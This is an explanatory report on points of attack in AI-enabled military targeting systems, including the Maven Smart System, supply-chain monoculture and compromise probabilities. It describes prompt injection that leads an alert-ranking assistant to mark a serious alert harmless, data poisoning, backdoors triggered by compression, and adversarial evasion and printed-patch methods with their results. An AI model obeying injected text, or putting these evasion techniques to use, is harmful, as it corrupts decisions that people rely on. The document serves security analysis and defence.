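# Points of attack in AI-enabled military systems, and the difficulty of detecting manipulation

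## The parts of an AI-enabled defence system

Armed forces use machine-learning software to find objects in imagery, sort intelligence, plan operations and steer uncrewed vehicles. Such software makes mistakes on its own, but an adversary can also cause them, for instance by getting a targeting tool to overlook a rocket launcher or to label a bus as one. Manipulation is deliberate interference meant to change what a system outputs or does. A system's attack surface is the set of all points at which an adversary can affect it or extract information from it. Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary error, and the difficulty depends on which part of the system the adversary has reached.

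### Models, training and weights

A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. To find trucks in aerial photographs using rules, a programmer would have to describe what a truck looks like from above, in snow, under netting or half hidden behind a wall. It is easier to collect many photographs, pay people to draw a box around every truck, and run a procedure that searches for numbers that let the program reproduce those boxes. These numbers are called the model's weights, and the search for them is called training.

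Training goes in small steps. The model processes some photographs with its current weights, and a formula measures how far its boxes lie from the human ones. The procedure then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

It repeats this over the whole collection many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a narrower collection.

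A trained object detector takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Operators choose a threshold, and the software hides any box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false detections. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that 90% of boxes with that score are correct.

The first detector in the Pentagon's best-known AI project put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. An official paid a startup $120,000 to train it on unclassified drone video, as Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project. Special operators in Somalia later received a fuller version. It once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong, even though nobody had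 tampered with it.

A language model is trained in much the same way, on text instead of photographs. Its developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in web pages, books and computer code. They then train it further so that its continuations serve as answers. A user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model extends it one fragment at a time.

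An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a database search or a form for tasking a drone. The model's output triggers a tool, the result goes back into the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent can therefore act as well as produce text. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

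Commanders mostly use models of these kinds through a decision support system, which is software that processes data and gives commanders or analysts assessments, options or recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that because this software does not fire weapons, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover it. They think this is a mistake, since the software has already narrowed the options before a person chooses.

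Opacity means that people cannot tell from a model's weights or outputs why it produced a result. Even an engineer who can inspect every weight in a detector usually cannot say why it mistook a barn for a launcher.

### A notional targeting-support chain

A hypothetical brigade is looking for mobile rocket launchers in a border district. A drone and a commercial satellite photograph the area. An object detector processes the images and marks a box at one farm, labelled "launcher", with a score of 0.87. Fusion software, which matches reports that appear to describe the same object, links the box to a radio signal that a listening post picked up nearby an hour earlier and to a villager's social media post about army trucks. A language model summarises the linked records in four sentences. An analyst reads the summary, opens the original image if there is time, and passes the case to a commander,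 who may order a strike, ask for another look or do nothing.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, heat and radar echoes from the ground | Images with a time and a position | The unit that flies the drone; the satellite company |
| Object detector | Images | Boxes with labels, scores and coordinates | A government imagery agency, with contractors who label the training images |
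| Fusion software | Detections, signals reports, open-source posts | One record per suspected object, with links to its sources | A software integrator |
| Language model | Those records, attached documents, the analyst's question | A written summary | A commercial AI developer trains it; the integrator connects it |
| Analyst | The summary, and the image if the analyst opens it | A recommendation | The unit, through training and procedure |
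| Commander | The recommendation | A decision | The chain of command |

Each stage passes on only a small part of the information it receives. The fusion software receives a bounding box and a score, but not the pixels they were based on. The commander receives a paragraph summarising a record that was itself derived from the box. An analyst can go back to the original photograph, but haste and automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated output too readily) make this less likely.

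Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example in which AI agents combine intercepted conversations, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage. The software then pairs the chosen target with aircraft and munitions. When the target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius.

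### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the closest real counterpart to the chain among systems with much public information. It is the US armed forces' main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. The data company Palantir builds the software, which grew out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to run machine learning on drone video. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents, so much of its information comes from the people who build or buy the product.

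US Central Command's copy of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had since risen considerably. Detectors mark possible targets in drone and satellite imagery with yellow boxes on a shared map. Blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In the same program, a user can select a detection, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

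Language models sit on top of this. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time, which is close to the summarising stage of the notional chain. One Palantir tool answers questions about documents that users upload, and another lets units build their own assistants. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an outside company's AI system sent detections to the platform, where an agent could query and analyse them. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that, according to officials, the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

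The system depends on several organisations, which change over time. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the Smart System move entirely to the AI office and that the Army handle future contracts with Palantir.

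Maven's outside suppliers have also changed. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse in 2019 after employees protested. Kraus writes that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by another company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Maven's language model had been Anthropic's Claude, the first from a leading developer to run on classified networks. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. The designation obliges vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged it in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

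The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command and armed service has the system. Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, all Marine Corps commands, including reserves, can use it on any network their members are authorised to use. Before that, only certain Marine units could use it, and only on a secret-level network. The AI office's chief said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

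It has also been used heavily in war. CSIS reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and the AI office's chief, Cameron Stanley, credits it with helping them strike 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 soldiers matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. These figures measure speed and volume, not the share of detections that were correct. Without that baseline, an outsider has little basis for judging whether a run of errors is unusual. CSIS says the system speeds up targeting without reducing analytical rigour, but it cites no error rate to support this.

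### How far deployment has gone

Maven is the most prominent part of a much wider programme. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the whole Department of War, as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) set up seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the project's aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven.

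Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by statute. He accepted the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its users intend.

Another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models from Google, OpenAI and others. Most of the uses officials describe are office work, such as market research for procurement staff, and the version of Grok added in August 2026 is cleared for controlled but unclassified information. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI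 Partnership*. By the end of August 2026, the department counted over 1.7 million users among its more than 3 million personnel. In September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that a senior official had put usage at more than 2 million people in a single week. These are the department's own counts, and they do not measure how much staff rely on the answers.

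NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in the spring of 2025. Ukraine has received Maven's output without running the system. From 2022, a US Army corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed their approximate positions to Ukrainian forces, sending as many as 267 in a single day.

In the autumn of 2026, after an executive order, US federal agencies began writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, and the office's programmes continue unchanged.

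### What an attacker can harm

Security engineers commonly classify the damage an attacker can do to an information system by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can learn what the system holds. Integrity means data, software and outputs are what they should be, with no unauthorised changes. Availability means the system works when people need it.

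The attacks on military AI that Kunertova (2026) lists in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* fit these headings fairly easily. Spies who copy a model's weights breach confidentiality. An adversary can damage integrity by corrupting training data or feeding a sensor false signals, and availability by blinding the sensor, cutting a data relay or wrecking a data centre. Her study, a foresight exercise for the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, describes possible attacks without counting past ones.

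AI makes confidentiality harder to judge. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, in which a logistics unit loads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans into an AI system and asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. Each input is properly protected, but the answer is a list of weak points that no single document contained.

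Integrity is the main concern in what follows, because its loss is the easiest of the three to miss. If a jammer cuts the drone's video link, the brigade's analyst sees a blank screen and knows that something is wrong. But if someone tampers with the images or the detector, the box at the farm might score 0.40 and fall below the display threshold. The map would still refresh and the summary would still arrive on time, but without the launcher. An ordinary miss would look the same to the analyst. Kunertova considers the vulnerabilities of military AI not new in kind, which is disputed, but expects foreign interference to become harder to distinguish from a system failure as the systems become more complex.

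## Why adding AI multiplies the points of attack

Before the brigade had any models, an analyst studied the drone's photographs directly. An enemy who wanted to hide a rocket launcher could throw a net over it, jam the video link, break into the network, or mislead the analyst. These methods still work against the notional chain. The enemy can now also tamper with the labelled photographs used to train the detector, alter the detector's weights, feed the fusion software a false report, or plant a sentence in text that the language model will process.

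Adding AI to a military system creates more points of attack in four ways. It adds components, each with several stages in its life cycle. It makes the system depend on outside data. It feeds one model's output into the next program. And developers often build many different systems on the same base model, a general-purpose model that they adapt to particular tasks.

### Components, stages and outside data

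*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides the AI part of a system into learned models, data, software, hardware and the run-time environment (the software that lets a model run on a particular machine). Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, follow a model from data collection and labelling through training to deployment and use, and find that each phase exposes something new to an attacker.

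Compressing a model is a routine step that can add a point of attack. To fit a detector onto a drone's small computer, engineers store its weights less precisely, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 32. Academic researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that this rounding triggers harmful behaviour. A laboratory that tested only the full-precision version would find nothing wrong.

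Conventional software also has suppliers, builds and updates. But a conventional program is more or less complete when it enters service, whereas developers keep retraining and redeploying a machine-learning system throughout its life, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). Each round adds new data and new weights that someone must check. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), so there are many such rounds to check.

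Much of the data used to train AI systems comes from outside the organisations that use them. Smith and Ingram write that collecting and labelling enough data costs so much that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets. Kunertova points out that armed forces also train their models mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier wars, neither of which may resemble the next war. Once in service, the system continues to take in outside material, such as social media posts about army trucks. The brigade decides who can log in to its fusion software, but it can't control who writes those posts.

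Esti Peshin, a former head of Israel Aerospace Industries' cyber division, argued in The Jerusalem Post that civilian computer vision, cloud services and open-source libraries bring commercial vulnerabilities into military systems, along with dependencies that the buyer cannot see. She writes from an industry perspective and offers no military cases, but the Maven programme's changes of supplier show how many outside companies one system can involve.

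### Outputs that become inputs

Each stage of the notional chain takes the previous stage's output as data. Suppose an adversary gets the detector to mark a launcher at an empty farm. The fusion software links the false box to a real radio signal nearby, and the language model writes that imagery and signals both point to a launcher. The case now looks stronger than it did at the detector, although nobody has found any more evidence. If contractors later use the stored detections as training examples, the false launcher also influences the next detector.

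The table shows where interference can enter. It follows Smith and Ingram's five parts and the life-cycle phases in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), and adds the sensors, the fusion software and the analyst.

| Component | Stage | Type of interference | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and labels | Collection, training | Inserting or mislabelling examples (data poisoning) | Integrity |
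| Base model from a supplier | Acquisition | Hidden behaviour, or malicious code in the model file | Integrity |
| Weights | Storage, packaging | Altering the file, or copying it | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Compressed copy of the model | Conversion, deployment | Behaviour that appears only after compression | Integrity |
| Language model and the documents it reads | Operation | Instructions hidden in text (prompt injection) | Integrity |
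| Interface for querying a model | Operation | Repeated queries that copy the model or extract training data | Confidentiality |
| Software libraries | Development, updates | A malicious package in place of the real one | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Sensors | Operation | Blinding, false signals, disguised objects (evasion) | Availability, integrity |
| Fusion software | Operation | False reports that support or contradict a detection | Integrity |
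| Processors, data centres, cables | Throughout | Physical damage, power cuts, tampered chips | Availability, integrity |
| Logs and performance records | Throughout | Deleting or changing entries | Integrity |
| Analyst | Operation | Phishing, deception | All three |

The points of attack in the first six rows exist only because the system contains a model. The other six would also exist in an older command system, although a model can make them more damaging. For example, an enemy that captured a drone used to get a camera and a radio. It may now also get the architecture and weights of a detector, a risk that *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) raises for deployed military models.

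### The arithmetic of many components

Suppose an adversary has the same chance, p, of compromising each of n components, and that success against one has no bearing on the others. Any one component holds with probability 1 − p. All of them hold with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one falls is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each component independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6% for 5 components and 33% for 20, and it passes 50% at 35. To reduce the risk of a 20-component system to that of a 5-component system, defenders would have to cut the chance for every component from 2% to about 0.5%.

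The 2% is an assumption chosen to show the shape of the curve, not a measured rate. Real components also differ in how easily they can be compromised, and adversaries look for the weak one. If nineteen components each have a 0.1% chance of compromise and the twentieth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised is 21.5%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the twentieth.

Independence is the shakier assumption. Suppose that all 20 components rest on one base model and that the adversary can get in only through that model, again with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one component is compromised drops from 33% to 2%, but a successful attack now compromises all 20. If the components were independent, the chance of all 20 being compromised would be 0.02^20, which is effectively zero. The average number of compromised components is 0.4 in both cases.

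Shared weaknesses matter most for cross-checks. If the brigade checks one detector with a second, independent one, the adversary defeats both with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or once in 2,500 attempts. If both detectors inherit all their weaknesses from the same base model, the adversary defeats both 2% of the time, or once in 50 attempts. Even if only half of each detector's 2% comes from the common base and the other half from its own parts, the adversary defeats both about 1% of the time, which is 25 times the rate for independent detectors.

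### When many systems share one model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few general-purpose models, most of them American or Chinese, already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. The same could happen wherever military units build their own assistants on a few commercial language models, as they can inside Maven.

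Buying from several companies seems the obvious remedy. It works only if the companies' models fail on different inputs, and Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure that. They ask how many distinct attacks an adversary needs in order to compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, and divide the answer by the size of the pool:

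systemic robustness = (fewest attacks that together compromise the chosen share) ÷ (number of models)

In a pool of 20 models, an 85% share is 17 models. The score is the number of different doctored images needed to fool that many models, divided by 20. If one image fools all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If every model needs its own image, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. Testing each model separately could give identical results in both cases.

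The researchers' clearest experiments used small programs that read handwritten digits. Defeating a pool of models with varied designs and training data took more distinct attacks than defeating a pool whose members differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then trained 20 varied models further on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" model (distillation). This substantially reduced the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool, and attacks on individual models succeeded at least as often as before. Pools of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude Opus also scored lower than the pools they came from. The attacker in these experiments could see inside every model, which an enemy facing a classified detector usually could not. The work therefore shows how shared weaknesses arise, but not how common they are in military systems.

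Models that were not trained from a common teacher model may still make the same mistakes. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. Trading agents are very different from launcher detectors, but the result counts against assuming that the Pentagon's language models will make independent errors because they come from several suppliers. The same concern applies to defence software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when closely related models write, guard and test a program, the three stages lose the independence that made layering them worthwhile.

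In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that critics of using one system everywhere have relied too heavily on the comparison with a field planted with one crop. A single system can combine the outputs of many algorithms in an ensemble, which they argue can do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. So using one system everywhere is not dangerous in itself. But an ensemble helps against an adversary only to the extent that its algorithms are vulnerable to different attacks.

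Before relying on a second model, a buyer can test whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes giving five fraud-detection agents the same transactions, including kinds of fraud absent from their training, to see whether they confidently make the same mistakes. The brigade could do the same with doctored photographs. A clean result would not rule out shared mistakes on kinds of doctoring that the testers hadn't thought of.

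### Why one compromise may not be enough

The formula gives the chance that an adversary gets in at one or more points, which is different from the chance that the brigade fails to find the launcher. Imagery, the listening post and social media all report on the farm. If the fusion software flags a site whenever any one of them reports a launcher, an adversary must corrupt all three to hide it. If each has an independent 2% chance of being corrupted, the chance that all three are is 0.0008%.

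The same rule makes it easy to invent a launcher, since one false report is enough and there is a 5.9% chance that the adversary can corrupt at least one source. Requiring all three sources to agree swaps the chances of hiding and inventing a launcher, while requiring any two to agree makes both about 0.12%. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the commander is more worried about missing a launcher or striking an empty farm.

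All the brigade's sources pass through one language model before reaching the commander. If the adversary has a 2% chance of making that model leave the site out, the chance of hiding the launcher from the commander is at least 2%, no matter how many sources the brigade adds or how well they work. An analyst who opens the original photograph bypasses the model.

### Whether the vulnerabilities are new

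In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) argues that AI-enabled systems are open to cyber attack "in ways that traditional military platforms are not". Her argument, in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security-policy group, relies mainly on attacks against integrity and confidentiality. Corrupted training data could lead a system to mistake friendly forces for hostile ones, altered drone imagery could disguise a mobile launcher, and an attacker could infer secret training data from a model's behaviour. She thinks such attacks often take less skill and money than building the system did, so poorer states and armed groups could carry them out. She also warns that failures could spread through closely networked forces. She concedes that attacks on availability, such as flooding a service with traffic, are not new. Her examples are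 hypothetical, and the commentary documents no attack on a fielded military model.

Kunertova argues that the vulnerabilities are familiar from cyber security but their consequences have changed. Once a force depends on AI to see and decide, interference that used to be a nuisance can blind it in a crisis.

She reached this view by doing desk research and background interviews, testing the resulting assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, and then writing scenarios of how military AI might develop. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. NATO funded the work. The experts she consulted thought four attacks were most likely: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms with data that fits no pattern, cutting undersea cables, and spying in suppliers'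 laboratories. They ranked humans as the most vulnerable element, because of phishing, manipulation, cognitive bias and fading skills. Data and algorithms came next, and computing power last.

Of the four attacks, only misinformation directly corrupts what the system reports. Operators tend to notice blinded sensors and cut cables, and spying doesn't change the output. The list doesn't include the poisoned training data that worries Saltini. It does include cutting cables, which Kunertova counts as part of computing power, the element her experts considered least vulnerable, so likelihood and vulnerability are separate judgements.

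Expert judgement like this can show what informed people expect, identify routes of attack that a purely technical study would miss, and give planners a starting point, but it cannot supply rates. Kunertova does not give the number of participants or explain how they arrived at the ranking, so readers cannot tell whether it reflects a near-consensus or a narrow majority. People in one room also influence each other, so ten similar opinions are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Experts also know only about past attacks that somebody noticed. If manipulation of models is hard to detect, they will tend to underrate it, and humans may rank first partly because phishing leaves evidence.

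Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new kind. Kunertova is right about harms, since everything in the table falls under confidentiality, integrity or availability. Smith and Ingram also lend her support, judging that an intruder with network access will often find it more practical to attack the software and files around a model than to compute a subtly misleading input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, takes a position between the two. It treats poisoning, backdoors and model theft as risks inherited from older machine learning and now magnified by larger data pipelines and shared suppliers. The new points of attack it identifies include the software that fetches documents for language models and coordinates their work.

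Saltini's case is stronger on defences. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a weights file since the supplier signed it, but it can't show what the model learned before that. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives structural reasons why conventional supply-chain defences fall short, including that a model's output can vary from run to run and that one model can descend from several others. Saltini's and Kunertova's recommendations are closer than their premises suggest. Saltini wants humans in charge, a way to return to manual control, and research on defences. Kunertova wants rehearsed backup systems, vetted data and regular data-poisoning drills with industry, measures that would make little sense if ordinary network security were enough.

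### Penetration without a break-in

Organisations have long hired testers to attack their own systems. Such a penetration test usually succeeds when the tester gets hold of a resource, such as a password, an administrator's account or a database. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this standard misses attacks that leave every resource untouched. It proposes that an adversary has penetrated an AI-enabled system when they make it behave in a way that violates one of its operational objectives. Under this definition, the adversary must have a feasible route, and the tester must state in advance what access the adversary has.

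Their worked example is an assistant that ranks security alerts for human analysts. An outsider with no password puts text on a web page that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant treats the text as an instruction and marks a serious alert as harmless. The outsider has made the assistant fail at its job without compromising its servers, accounts or weights.

For the brigade, the objective might be that the commander's summary must never omit a launcher visible in the imagery unless an analyst has looked at the image. The testers would list the model outputs that affect this objective and the places where an outsider could influence them, define failure, run attack scenarios and report the evidence. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they would run each scenario many times, with and without the interference. If the summary omitted the launcher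 in 3 of 100 runs without interference and 30 of 100 runs with it, they would treat the 3 as ordinary error and the difference as evidence of penetration.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary error from the definition. They treat a wrong output with no feasible adversary behind it as a quality problem, and an output that an adversary can shift without defeating an objective as a susceptibility, which may call for more testing or for giving the model less authority. Some penetrations happen only under particular settings or permissions, so a test that finds none covers only the scenarios that were run. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments behind it, and leaves open how many successful runs should count as proof and how to write objectives precisely enough to test. An objective such as "support sound targeting decisions" would be too vague.

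The definition is also easier for testers to apply than for operators, because a tester plants the interference and can run the same case without it. An analyst who receives a summary that mentions no launcher has no clean run to compare it with and doesn't know whether an adversary was involved.

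## Deceiving a model through its sensors

An adversary can make the brigade's detector miss the launcher by changing what the camera records, without tampering with the brigade's computers. Such an attack, called evasion, changes a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The weights stay as the supplier signed them, so checking the model file will not reveal the attack.

### How a small change can flip the answer

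Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Evasion turns this around. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to increase the error, looking for the change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, which a computer stores as a list of brightness values, and y is the correct answer. The model f turns the altered image x + δ into an output, and the loss L measures how far that output is from y. Researchers often measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, by the largest shift in any one brightness value, and ε is the maximum size allowed. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can shift every value by up to 8 levels, which most people would struggle to see.

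The search resembles training. For each value in the image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the loss, makes that change, and repeats the process. To make the detector report a launcher at an empty farm, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the answer "launcher".

A model in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label it can assign. The border between two regions is called a decision boundary, and an image can lie surprisingly close to one. For example, a very simple model might multiply each brightness value in an image by a weight, add up the results and label the image "launcher" if the total is above zero. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who shifts each value by only 0.01, always in the direction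 that lowers the total, lowers it by 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 2. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically changes the total by about 0.004. An image with a total of 1.5 would therefore still be labelled "launcher" after the noise, but not after the attack.

For small changes to one image, real detectors often behave roughly like a sum, although they are more complicated. A detector can therefore pass every test with grainy or badly lit photographs and still fail on a deliberately altered image.

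### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the weights to work out in which direction to change each pixel to mislead the model. An enemy who has captured a drone with its detector intact may have them. Others can train a substitute model, build the attack against that, and hope it also works on the real one. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built against one model works on another.

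*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, measures how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker. The researchers trained a simple model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, until it labelled 73% of them correctly. They then attacked it five times, with a different level of knowledge about it each time.

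| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy improved the defender's accuracy by only 10 percentage points, while the weakest attack reduced it by 55. When the researchers blurred the uninformed attacker's training images to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy recovered to only 20%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories. They warn that the figures would differ for other models. All the attacks changed the pixels directly in the computer.

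The defences tested had drawbacks too. A force could split its training data, build several models and keep spares in case someone stole the weights of the first. Three such models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10 to 12% against the ignorant attacker, worse than the single model they would replace. Scrambling the pixels before the model received them made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%.

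### From pixels to printed patches

An enemy must get into the network between the camera and the model to alter every pixel. Zhang and colleagues set this route aside because an intruder with that much access could do more destructive things. They also note that the intruder could alter data subtly and stay in the network. This may be more useful than destruction to an enemy who wants the brigade to keep trusting its map.

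An enemy without network access has to change the scene. The usual method in research is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a detector fail when it is in the camera's view. The limit ε on how much each pixel can change does not apply to a patch, which can completely change its own small part of the image. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes, citing earlier work, that attacks can go beyond the limits most academic studies assume. But the pattern has to work after printing, in sunlight, from different angles and through a camera that the enemy does not control.

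*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) continues work that dates back at least to 2020, when researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, explored patches as camouflage against aerial detection. Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a widely used older detector, which they had trained further on overhead photographs of cars and whose weights they knew. One patch, printed at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the car's roof. Another design put three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around the car.

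Woo and Lee first pasted the patches into images digitally. Without a patch, the detector had a mean average precision of 56%. This standard score, from 0 to 100%, falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or puts boxes in the wrong place. The roof patch reduced it to 6% and the ground strips to 7%. But a roof patch with a random pattern reduced it to 20%, so covering the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop in performance mainly to the optimised pattern. Their other measure is better evidence for this, because the optimised roof patch cut the detector's confidence that any object was present by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one.

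The order changed outdoors, where a camera about 40 metres above a side street and a drone about 60 metres above a car park filmed three cars with and without printed patches. In the street, a roof patch cut average confidence to between 0.20 and 0.34 of its normal level, while the ground strips cut it to 0.43 in one test and 0.75 in another. The difference is probably because a roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips, or a new viewing angle, change how the strips line up with the car. In the car park, the roof patch cut confidence to 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 of its normal level. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to an earlier study, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

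These averages do not directly give the share of frames in which a car disappeared. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the operator hides boxes that score below 0.5, a ratio of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.27 and the box disappears, while a ratio of 0.75 lowers it to 0.68 and the box stays.

When the researchers added simulated fog, rain, snow, changes of light and autumn colours to the digital images, the detector's precision on cars without a patch fell from 56% to 34%. The roof patch reduced it further, to 7%. A single missed car was weaker evidence of an attack in bad weather, because the detector missed many more cars even without a patch.

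An effective patch also tends to look odd. Ground strips with fairly sharp patterns cut the detector's confidence by about 80%, while strips that the researchers had smoothed to almost one colour cut it by 47%. An analyst who opened the photograph would probably notice the sharper strips, but a successful patch removes the detection box that would have given the analyst a reason to open the photograph.

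### The case that the threat is overstated

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They imagined a force using cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals to search for a valuable enemy asset, and asked what it would take to hide the asset from each.

To test attacks on cameras, researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with patches attached to it or lying along its route, while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors. In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the real footage, they sometimes made a detector identify the Jeep as two objects or misplace the box around it, but the effect stopped above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers judged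 that from realistic distances a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which would rule out hiding anything that moves.

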